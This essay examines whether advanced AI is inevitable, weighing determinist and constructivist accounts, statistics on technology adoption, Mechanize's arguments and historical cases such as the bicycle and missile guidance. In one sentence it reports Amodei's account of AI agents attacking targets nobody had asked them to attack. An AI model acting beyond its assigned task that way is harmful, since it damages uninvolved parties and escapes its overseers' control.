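# Is advanced AI deployment inevitable? What restraints on surveillance technology show

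## What does it mean to say that a technology is inevitable?

Technological inevitability is the idea that a technology will arrive whatever particular people, companies or governments decide. People have said this of the printing press and the car, and many of those who build, fund or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now say the same of it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made the case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling the idea of halting AI, or even slowing it by much, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that powerful AI has a simple recipe of enough data and enough computing power, so if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, he expected authoritarian countries to keep going, because the economic and military value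 is enormous and nobody has a way to enforce a halt on them. He judged that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the moment humans invented the transistor.

A statement like this could mean at least four things, and people who argue about inevitability often slide from one to another:

- The existence claim: someone, somewhere, will build the technology.
- The spread claim: nearly everyone who could use it will end up using it.
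- The form claim: it will take one particular shape, with these features and these uses.
- The timing claim: it will come by about a certain date.

In the passage above, Amodei makes an existence claim, that someone will create powerful AI, and a timing claim, that nobody can substantially slow it. Elsewhere in the essay he treats spread separately and gives a wider range of dates for it. He thought AI more capable than any person might be one or two years away, but allowed one to five years for it to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs, because many firms adopt new tools slowly. He had already rejected the claim that the technology's form is inevitable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he called the technology's progress inexorable but thought people could change the order in which developers build things, the applications they choose and how they release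 them: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." A person can consistently accept the existence claim and reject the form claim, and much AI policy work is based on that combination.

### What would count against each claim

A ban in one city or country does not refute an existence claim, which says only that someone will build the technology, as long as somebody elsewhere can build it and wants to. Evidence against the claim would have to show that everyone able to build the technology had declined to for a long time, despite a real incentive. Such evidence is rare, and anyone who makes the claim without a date can always answer that the builder has yet to appear.

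Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, stated the claim most simply in 2019: "Technology happens because it is possible." A Guardian article that QOSHE reposted as *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) quotes the remark and replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices, and that people have restrained valuable technologies before. One of its examples is recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s, biologists who feared new risks first banned such experiments and then regulated them. Because the work came later and under rules, this history is evidence against claims that a technology must arrive in a particular form or at a particular time, but it is only weak evidence against Altman's remark, since the work still happened. Human cloning is a better counterexample because no one has credibly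 shown a cloned person, although few people have badly wanted one, so the incentive was weak.

For AI, the existence question is already partly settled. Capable AI systems, meaning general-purpose AI at or near the current frontier that can carry out long, skilled tasks, are in use now. It is still unclear whether anyone will build the much stronger systems that developers expect next.

Claims that a technology will inevitably spread are easier to test. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) collects the versions in circulation: companies hear that they will fall behind without AI, teachers hear that students who cannot use it will not find work, and defence planners hear that China and Russia are already investing. In each version, those who abstain face consequences they cannot bear, so the evidence against it would be people who keep abstaining and get by. A single city whose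 police force really does go without a given tool can refute the strict claim that no force can do without it. Refuting the looser claim that most forces will adopt the tool would take many such cities.

Eisikovits offers smartphones as a precedent. They seemed to be a permanent part of life until evidence of harm to teenagers accumulated and school districts across the United States began to ban them. Pupils still have phones after school, so the example shows only that institutions can reverse the spread of a popular technology in one setting. That is less than Eisikovits wants to show, but it still contradicts a strict claim that the spread of a technology is inevitable. He also points out that AI companies profit from adoption and so benefit when the public thinks it is unavoidable. Their interest is a reason to check the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

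The claim that a technology must take a particular form fails if the same technique takes different forms in different places, or if a seller removes a feature and stays in business. For example, one police force might use facial recognition to compare a suspect's photograph with stored images after a crime, while another uses it to check everyone who walks past a camera against a watchlist. Residents of the two cities live under quite different systems, and that difference may matter more to them than the invention of the software.

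For claims about timing, a missed date is weak evidence by itself, because engineers are often late for their own reasons. To count for much, the delay has to come from a decision. By September 2026, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. In November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

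So within a year the existence claim still stood, but the timing claim had weakened somewhat. This was a change of degree, since Amodei's January essay had already allowed for "a slight moderation", in which democracies would deny chips to autocracies and use part of the resulting lead to proceed more carefully. That September, Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called an AI slowdown "unrealistic" and doubted that the United States and China would coordinate, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’*. His claim is about the timing of the whole field, and Anthropic's six-week delay does not show that the field will arrive later.

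Some statements that sound like predictions are partly preferences. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that European governments said halting AI was not an option, which can mean "we cannot" or "we do not want to". Evidence about past restraint bears only on the claim that we cannot. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he evidently thinks one company can stop, but he doubts that all of them can.

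Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes both halves of Amodei's phrase. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the Chinese government would do if the United States moved first.

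### Determinism, constructivism and fatalism

Two academic traditions underlie the everyday claims. One is technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path largely of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Claims of inevitability rely mostly on the first idea, that technology follows its own path. Someone could accept that technology shapes society, as the car reshaped cities, and still think that different laws and investments would have led to fewer cars.

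Hard determinists hold that each invention leads to the next by a technical logic and that institutions adjust afterwards, which leaves society almost no influence over the process. The start-up Mechanize has defended a view close to this for AI. Soft determinists also treat technology as a leading cause of social change, but they hold that social conditions affect whether a society adopts an invention, how people use it and what follows. Constructivists hold that social groups, interests and institutions determine which technologies are built, in what form and for what use. They argue that technologies could have developed differently, and they often start with objects whose final shape now looks obvious, such as the bicycle.

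Soft determinism and constructivism can be hard to tell apart in a single case, but they are easier to distinguish across many. If restricted technologies keep returning in much the same form, hard determinism is the better explanation. If restrictions regularly change a technology's form or timing without stopping it, soft determinism fits. Lasting differences between places that have the same tools and similar incentives would favour constructivism.

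According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), academic specialists mostly favour social shaping, while nearly every influential American who talks about AI presents it as a force acting on society from outside. The magazine's main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who warned in October 2025 that AI could destroy perhaps 100 million American jobs in ten years. But Sanders also proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund public health care, and insisted that the worst outcome was avoidable. His position is soft determinism at most, because he takes the technology's arrival as given but treats its consequences as a matter for politics.

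Fatalism is the stronger belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone chooses. A determinist can accept that choices affect the outcome and hold that those choices have causes of their own. Companies build AI because their managers choose to, and the managers choose to because rivals, investors and governments press them. Most of Amodei's January argument is determinist in this way, though his line about the transistor sounds fatalist. He predicts how companies and states will choose, and one of his premises is that no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists. Creating such a mechanism would weaken his conclusion, whereas a fatalist would think it made no difference. By saying that others would build AI "nearly" as fast, he also concedes that one company's refusal would delay it a little.

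The difference matters in practice because believing that a technology is inevitable can help make it so. People who think resistance is useless do not resist, and people who are certain a rival will succeed hurry to get there first. Technology and Society describes the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, written chiefly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned President Roosevelt that uranium could yield extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling the ore from Czechoslovak mines. The warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists believed they were racing Germany, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The episode shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can be enough to start a race, though it does not show that the world would otherwise have stayed free of nuclear weapons, since another state might have built them later.

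Researchers can also study what causes people to believe that a technology is inevitable. Dotson (2015) treats this belief as something that citizens develop through everyday experience, under constraints they did not choose. Someone who has never lived in a town where it is easy to do without a car, for example, will find it hard to imagine such a town.

### Development, deployment, restraint and displacement

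Development means making a system that works, and deployment means using it outside testing. Anthropic's six-week delay held back development, whereas a city that bans its police from using facial recognition restricts deployment but leaves the software on the market. An AI developer that keeps a model from the public but uses it for its own research is still deploying it under this definition. Amodei's worry about AI that speeds up the building of AI is partly about this kind of internal use.

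Restraint is any decision not to build, use or sell a technology, or to delay or limit doing so, despite a reason to go ahead. The last condition matters most, because a product that flopped or that nobody could afford is no evidence that people can hold back. Restraint also covers much more than outright bans. A company shows restraint when it ships a product without its most intrusive feature, and so does a legislature when it adopts a moratorium, a temporary ban that often has a set end date.

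Displacement occurs when a restricted use continues through another vendor, agency, place or tool. Suppose a city bars its police from running face searches. If a detective emails a suspect's photograph to a colleague in the next county, who runs the search and sends back a name, the city has complied with the letter of its law but the search has still taken place.

### Why surveillance technology is a useful test

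Surveillance technologies meet the condition about incentives better than most. They work well enough that police forces, intelligence agencies and shops keep paying for them. Many contain AI, since software that matches faces or reads license plates learns to do so from examples. People have also fought over these technologies long enough for us to see some restrictions erode and others hold. Americans were arguing about wiretaps in court in the 1920s, and governments have disagreed with engineers over encryption since at least the 1990s.

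Surveillance technology is an imperfect comparison for AI. A police force that gives up face matching does not lose ground to the force in the next county, whereas Amodei's argument rests on rivalry between companies and between states. Surveillance cases also mostly concern deployment, so they allow fairly direct tests of claims about a technology's spread, form and timing, but almost no test of claims about whether it will exist.

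Four questions make the cases comparable.

1. Was the technology usable and wanted? If it did not work, or had no buyers, its absence needs no further explanation and the case drops out.

2. What stopped or changed it? The answer may be a statute, a lawsuit, a public campaign or a company's own decision. Sometimes the honest answer is cost, and then the case says little about restraint.

3. How long did that last? A pause of a few months tells against a precise timing claim and not much else. A restriction that outlives the officials who passed it, and a change of government or a crime wave as well, is much better evidence against a spread claim.

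4. Did the function return by displacement? The question concerns the function, meaning what the technology did for its users, because a product can vanish while another supplier does the same job. It is probably the hardest of the four to answer, since an agency that has found a way round a ban has little reason to announce it.

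## Why do some people think technology follows a fixed path?

Determinists usually start from four observations. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Societies with no contact with one another have developed similar tools. Countries that reject a powerful technology tend to fall behind those that adopt it. These observations do not all support the same kind of inevitability claim, and a person can accept one and doubt the rest.

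### Inventions depend on earlier inventions

The American economist Heilbroner (1967) argued in *Do Machines Make History?* that all societies that develop technology must follow the same path. In his view, a society could not develop the steam mill without first having the hand mill, or nuclear power without first having electricity, because technical progress follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance".

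He knew of no empirical studies on the question, so he offered three suggestive facts. First, different people often make the same discovery at the same time. Second, technology seems to advance in small steps, since nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, he believed many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

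He thought technology followed this order because people can build only what they understand and what their workshops can make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast fairly accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries also have to adapt their products to the new machine, which requires specialised firms and capital that build up slowly.

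A historical "tech tree", described by its builder in the magazine Asterisk, roughly maps such dependencies, linking more than 1,550 technologies through over 1,700 connections. One chain runs from Samuel Colt's revolver to the revolving camera with which the astronomer Pierre Janssen photographed the transit of Venus in 1874, then to Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", and probably from there to Thomas Edison's film camera of 1891. The tree supports Heilbroner's general idea that inventions build on earlier ones. But a link of this kind means only that one invention influenced another, so film cameras might well have been invented without any influence from guns.

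Prerequisites also set only the earliest date at which people could make something, and people sometimes take much longer to make it. Glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are much older, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, a few decades after Europeans had built fully mechanical clocks. Older hourglasses may have broken without leaving a trace, but on present evidence people had what they needed for some 1,300 years before they made one.

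Heilbroner accepted that society influences where technology advances. The French introduced interchangeable parts and the English later did so independently, but neither country adopted the system widely, for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition.

He was more cautious about the other half of determinism, the claim that technology shapes society. Steam-powered factories needed workers who kept strict hours and managers to supervise them, but the Soviet Union had such factories too, so the technology did not determine who owned the factories. He expected the computer to create a need for technicians and bureaucrats, but would not say whether they would work for capitalists or commissars.

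Heilbroner also confined the thesis to one period, which he called "high capitalism and low socialism". Markets had taken over which machines were chosen and how they spread, while governments had only rudimentary means of guiding technology, so it felt like an outside force. He expected this to last until people created far more public control over technology. On this view, the path is fixed only under certain institutions, which people could in principle change. Heilbroner retreated further in a 1994 volume of essays edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx. According to Brian Martin, who reviewed the book, Heilbroner now held a soft determinism in which technology and society act on each other. Martin took that to be the standard position among historians of technology.

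### Several people often make the same invention

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions were inevitable. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

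*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) uses cases of simultaneous invention to argue that AI will automate all human work whatever anyone prefers. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that is trying to bring this about. They point out that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

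These cases are good evidence that progress rarely depends on one genius. If Bell had taken up another trade, people would still have had telephones at about the same time. This supports the claim that a technology will be invented and, once its prerequisites are in place, a rough claim about when.

Multiple discovery doesn't show that society had no influence. Hall and Héroult worked separately, but both had learned the same chemistry and lived in industrial economies with a use for cheap metal. Replacing one inventor with another changes none of those conditions, so such cases cannot show what would have happened under different laws or with different buyers. Ogburn and Thomas's list of inventions that people made twice also omits the ones that people could have made but never did, because nobody can list those.

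The count also depends on how loosely one describes an invention. According to Asterisk, Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in the Soviet Union in 1927, Texas Instruments and General Electric reinvented it in 1962, and Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical displays in 1968. One could call this one invention made several times or several different inventions.

To support determinism, Heilbroner cited a tally by S. C. Gilfillan of 21 basically different means of flying, 20 or 30 ways of controlling birth and four ways of making uranium explode. He took such clusters as a sign that invention follows an order. They are at least as good evidence that people will find some way of doing what they badly want to do, and that which way they find is not fixed in advance. Somebody was probably going to fly, but it was a separate question whether most passengers would travel by aeroplane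 or airship.

Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* reaches a similar position from research on innovation. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Clancy asks the same question about technology and how different it would be the second time. Inventors combine existing ideas, so the number of possible technologies is enormous, and inventors have explored these possibilities haphazardly. Technologies that get an early lead, often by luck, tend to keep it. This suggests that a second run would produce very different technology.

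On the other hand, useful technologies may be a small fraction of the possible ones, inventors can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes, and they can look ahead in a way that biological evolution cannot. Clancy concludes that policy can probably do a lot to change the timing, order and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major paradigms turn up eventually regardless. Nobody can rerun history to check, but if he is right, it is fairly safe to predict that a broad kind of technology will exist, though not what form it will take or when it will arrive.

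Barnett and colleagues apply their argument to the history of AI. They infer from the revenue of the chip company NVIDIA that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later. But the chips existed in such numbers because customers had decided to buy them, so when that computing power became available was partly a result of choices.

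Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, lists other decisions that affected the timing of general AI. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, though it could have kept the design secret. Donors backed OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although, by Drago's account, most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, but it is hard to believe the timing would have been the same had none of them been made.

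### Societies without contact have ended up with similar tools

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, emphasize how much the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common when Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, because shared schooling and markets cannot explain it. The peoples of the two continents had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both societies had irrigated fields, street grids around central squares, dyed cotton clothing, currency and the concept of zero. Both also had monarchs, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival at the valley floor.

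Their list leaves out what the Spanish had and the Aztecs lacked, such as steel and ocean-going ships. Any two large societies will have both similarities and differences. Drago focuses on the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts.

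Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed barrows, and that the Inca used llamas as pack animals even though llamas can pull carts. But he doesn't show that carts would have been worth the trouble on steep Andean roads. If they weren't, the Inca had found the efficient solution for their circumstances, and the example is consistent with determinism.

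Cases from the Islamic world are harder to explain that way. In the volume that Martin reviewed, the historian Richard Bulliet found that social barriers kept the mainstream culture in Islamic countries from adopting block printing, the harnessing of horses and wheeled transport before industrialisation.

A determinist can still answer that everyone got wheels in the end, since Mexico City is now full of cars. Drago objects that without a time limit, no evidence could count against this claim. He also distinguishes a technology's spread from its invention. Europeans brought wheeled transport to Mexico, so its presence there today doesn't show that the Aztecs would have developed it themselves.

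This charge of unfalsifiability is fair against the essay's broadest claim, that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses, because almost any history would fit it. To make the claim testable, someone would have to name a technology in advance, say how large its advantage is and set a date. *Human agency at stake*, another reply to Mechanize, doesn't go as far as Drago. It accepts that people discover the sequence of technologies rather than create it.

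### Countries that refuse a technology may lose to those that adopt it

Determinists can explain technology's path by pointing to competition, which works through human choices. The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this explanation in 2015, when most scholars used "technological determinism" dismissively. He first separated the claims they had grouped under that term. He also treated technology's independence and its power over society as matters of degree.

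Dafoe then argued that determinist and constructivist accounts can each be valid under different conditions, the most important being the scale of analysis. A historian who spends years in the archives of one engineering firm will find quarrels, abandoned designs and managers who changed their minds, while one who compares continents over several centuries will find guns, railways and electricity nearly everywhere. Martin reports that Thomas Misa, a contributor to the 1994 volume, similarly argued that determinism is difficult to sustain once one looks at the details. Anyone who calls a technology inevitable therefore needs to choose the scale that fits the decision. The worldwide spread of electricity over a century does not settle whether one city has to buy a particular camera system next year.

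Dafoe proposed military-economic adaptationism to explain why the large-scale pattern looks so regular. The idea is that military and economic competition weeds out societies that forgo advantageous technologies. Suppose societies adopt different technologies and institutions, for whatever reasons, and some combinations produce more wealth or stronger armies. Societies with weaker combinations then lose territory and trade, or copy their rivals to avoid losing them. Eventually the surviving societies resemble one another, even if many of their people would have preferred to live differently.

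Dafoe treated this adaptationist view as a special case of a general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which also allows for constructivist accounts. One way to distinguish adaptationist from constructivist accounts is by who does the selecting. Armies and markets do it in the adaptationist case, but customers, regulators or professional bodies could do it elsewhere, and might select for other qualities.

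This mechanism works only if the technology gives a real advantage, a rival can exploit a refusal to adopt it, and the advantage comes soon enough to matter. The last condition may not hold for some of the most important technologies. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer affect military strength broadly but with a delay, and partly by raising productivity elsewhere in the economy. A country that adopts such a technology a few years late might be at little disadvantage at first, though the disadvantage could become large later.

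#### A test over two centuries

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested whether competition between states speeds up the adoption of new technology. New technology has domestic opponents, such as established firms that stand to lose from it. They argue that a government that gives in to these opponents gains their support but leaves the country weaker in any dispute with another state.

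In their model, the pressure on the government depends on p/γ, where p is the chance of a dispute and γ measures how widely states differ in strength. When states are similar in strength, γ is small, and a modest improvement is enough to make a country stronger than several possible opponents. When a few states are far stronger than the rest, the same improvement rarely changes who would win. The model therefore predicts that governments will do more to support new technology when power is spread more evenly.

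To test this, Milner and Solstad used more than 90,000 yearly observations of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They calculated how fast the number of units per person grew for each technology in each country. They measured how concentrated power was among states using each state's average share of the world total for six resources: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. If s is a state's average share and n is the number of states, the index is √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]. It is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything.

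Milner and Solstad's regressions compare changes within the same country and technology over time, controlling for war, civil war, regime type and how much neighbouring countries use the technology. When the concentration index was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24 instead of 0.28, adoption grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, or about 31% faster. Over ten years, a country would gain roughly 72% more units per person at the faster rate and 52% at the slower one. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. When Milner and Solstad dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, the effect grew by about a fifth, as their theory implies.

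Swedish railways illustrate the process. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament debated and rejected state funding for them, and private schemes failed. After the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, politicians began to argue for railways on national defence grounds. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared them to fortifications. Parliament soon agreed to large public investment, and by the early 1870s railway building took almost 15% of government revenue.

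The statistical result is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so the number of separate comparisons is closer to the 188 years of data than to 90,000. Milner and Solstad also found the relationship when they ran the test on yearly world averages. But the data still cover only one international system, in which many other things changed over the same decades.

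Their evidence also concerns adoption, so it bears on when and how widely technologies spread. They looked for a link between concentration and the pace of invention among the twenty technologies and did not find one, so their results don't strengthen or weaken claims about whether a technology will come to exist. Because they chose technologies that many countries had come to use, they could measure what made governments adopt faster but not how often governments gave up something useful. They found that competition sometimes speeds adoption a great deal and sometimes barely at all, which supports soft determinism better than the idea of a fixed timetable.

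### People can give up a technology more easily when they have a substitute

Barnett and the other Mechanize founders acknowledge that people have restrained some technologies. They argue that the United States could nearly end nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity could still heat homes and run devices at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons, they say, had no such substitute, and were so much more powerful than conventional weapons that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread. The founders conclude that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, though people may be able to delay or regulate it.

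Drago points out that this claim is narrower than the one about the stream and the valley. It is also better, because it predicts which technologies people will be able to do without. Barnett and colleagues say human cloning fits the claim, since cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

Drago suspects that the reasoning is circular. A determinist can say that any technology people develop must have offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology they hold back can't have. The reasoning avoids circularity only if someone judges the advantage independently, before knowing what happened. That is possible for nuclear weapons, because governments could see their power as soon as the United States had used them.

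Even so, nuclear weapons support the existence claim much better than the spread claim. Nine countries have them, many others with the money and skill to build them do not, and there are far fewer warheads now than at the peak of the Cold War. Milner and Solstad cite research showing that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology, and suggest this was possible because power was concentrated in so few states. So when a technology has no substitute, a few strong states may be able to keep others from getting it, though they are unlikely to give it up themselves.

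The substitutes argument also makes some apparent successes look smaller. A country that gives up nuclear power and burns coal instead still gets its electricity, just from another source, which is a form of displacement.

Drago answers that people can create substitutes on purpose. For a long time, wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels. Governments and investors funded them anyway because of concern about the climate, and both are now competitive on cost. This is good evidence that people can partly choose which alternatives exist, although the change took decades and the world still burns a great deal of coal.

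For AI, the dispute is about whether systems that help people work could substitute for systems that replace them. Barnett and colleagues think they could not, because a person has to be present to use a tool. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still cleans one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago expects a large market for systems that help workers stay employed, but thinks developers must serve it soon, while ordinary people still have wages to spend. Neither side has shown how the costs of the two kinds of system would compare across most jobs.

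### What if every possible technology comes eventually?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more careful version of long-run determinism. Under this conjecture, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively stop.

The conjecture applies unless development efforts effectively cease. A ban in one country or a twenty-year pause in one field would not mean that they had, so neither would count against the conjecture. A civilisation that kept up research in general but permanently went without one important capability would contradict it. The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines, which fits Gilfillan's 21 means of flying. It holds that these capabilities will be obtained at some point but sets no date, so a person could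 accept it in full and still support a moratorium on live facial recognition or a slower pace of AI development.

Barnett and colleagues also believe the destination is fixed, but they draw a different lesson from it. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it, and they want to hasten it because they expect it to bring abundance and medical cures. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, calls himself a technodeterminist but rejects this reasoning. He thinks the British empire was bound to break up because Britain was too small to keep paying for it, but that how each country left mattered a great deal. Canada and Australia took over power gradually, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

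Keller does not want to stop American AI development, and he counts the lives that would be lost by delaying self-driving cars. But he thinks that moving faster gives society less time to prepare and raises every risk of the transition. He believes anyone who speeds up development has to justify doing so, and can't just say the outcome was inevitable.

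## How do social choices shape technology, and where does that account fall short?

Constructivists study how social groups settled disagreements about what a device was for while several designs were still competing. Determinists usually begin later, with the technologies that people ended up with.

### How the bicycle got its shape

The standard example is the bicycle, which Pinch and Bijker (1984) used to introduce the approach in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. They borrowed a rule from sociologists of science, who try to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Under this rule, a sociologist would not say that scientists believed in X-rays because X-rays exist, but believed in N-rays, a kind of radiation that a French physicist mistakenly reported in 1903, because they made an error. Applied to technology, the rule means that researchers may not explain the modern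 bicycle's success by saying it was the best design. People first had to decide what a good bicycle was, and in the 1870s they disagreed.

People disagreed about the Ordinary, or high-wheeler, a bicycle whose pedals drove a very large front wheel directly. A larger wheel took the rider further with each turn of the pedals, but a rider sitting that high could easily pitch over the handlebars. A researcher studying such a machine first identifies its relevant social groups, each made up of people who see it the same way. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* names manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling.

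Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretive flexibility" to describe how one machine meant different things to these groups. Young men rode for sport and to show off, while women and older men wanted safe transport. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) describes the dispute as one between speed and security. The groups disagreed about whether the Ordinary even worked, because it tested a rider's nerve but was impractical for everyday trips like going to the shops.

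The dispute reached closure when the groups came to accept one design. This can happen without anyone solving the original problem. Sellers may simply advertise that a machine is now safe, or people may accept a design because it solves a different problem, as they did with the air-filled tyre. John Boyd Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, but according to *The Social Construction*, a set of course notes on the case, few people liked it. It was ugly and awkward to engineer, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. Racers wanted the tyre once it proved faster. By 1898 people took it for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

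This is good evidence that a technology need not take one particular form, at least over a couple of decades. Nobody could have worked out the winning design from engineering alone, without knowing whether buyers would care most about speed, safety or comfort. But the air tyre also had to be faster, because otherwise racers would have had no reason to change their minds, whatever Dunlop told them.

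Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes strong from mild constructivism. Strong constructivists explain a design's success only by how groups interpreted and negotiated over it. Mild constructivists allow that a technology's real properties matter too. Brey classes Pinch and Bijker's approach as strong, but their own example fits the mild version better. In practice, mild constructivism is close to the soft determinism Heilbroner eventually adopted.

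Most bicycles now share a basic layout, so a determinist might argue that the groups merely took twenty years to find it. But closure is not always permanent. Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993) applied the same method to bikes that enthusiasts began building in the 1970s, long after the design had seemed settled.

### Missile accuracy under military competition

The bicycle is an easy case for constructivists because no country's security depended on its design. Donald MacKenzie chose a harder case in *Inventing Accuracy*, his history of nuclear missile guidance. If military competition determines the path of any technology, it should have determined this one. The United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race, and both land-based and submarine-based missiles became steadily more accurate after 1945.

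MacKenzie interviewed many of the people involved and found that they disagreed about whether accuracy was worth having. Dietrich Schroeer's 1994 review of the book for the American Physical Society summarises the dispute. The US Air Force wanted to destroy military targets such as missile silos, for which a near miss is of little use. The Navy intended its submarine missiles to threaten cities, which takes less precision, and it opposed greater accuracy.

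Engineers also disagreed about methods. They could guide a missile by radio, by sighting stars, by satellite, or by inertial guidance, in which instruments inside the missile track its movement without any outside signal. The gyroscopes alone had several rival designs. Personalities often decided these arguments more than technical contests did, especially the personality of Charles Stark Draper, whose MIT laboratory developed inertial guidance. The MX missile's highly accurate guidance system existed before anyone had chosen the missile itself for development.

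MacKenzie accepts that inertial guidance, once established, improved so regularly that its progress looked unstoppable. He calls this a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Engineers and officials expected accuracy to keep improving, so they raised the money and built the organisations that improved it.

Schroeer agreed that greater accuracy was not inevitable, but he thought MacKenzie's history was still consistent with a "technological imperative", a strong pressure that institutions can resist with effort. Engineers had many routes to accuracy, but they may still have felt strong pressure to reach it. Even the Navy had to keep buying better guidance, because a missile with a longer range needs it just to stay as accurate as before. Schroeer also thought people most easily give up a technology when a more attractive one replaces it, which is close to Barnett and colleagues' argument about substitutes.

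The Navy's resistance eventually ended. In 1990, about thirty years after its first submarine missiles entered service, it deployed the Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to attack silos. The Navy could also resist with little loss to the country as a whole, because the Air Force already had accurate missiles. The case therefore shows that one organisation can remain free to choose for decades during an arms race, but it is weaker evidence that a whole country would have made the same choice while its rival did not.

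### Why technologies become harder to change

The historian Thomas Hughes studied systems that include companies, banks and laws as well as machines. His work helps explain why separate inventors so often produce the same thing. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes how shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, both of which disturbed magnetic compasses. Guns could also fire further, so a compass error made a shell miss by more. By the eve of the First World War, several inventors, including Elmer Sperry, had introduced a gyrocompass, which does not depend on magnetism. They produced the same device partly because they faced the same fault in the same system, and money for fixing it was available because of an arms race.

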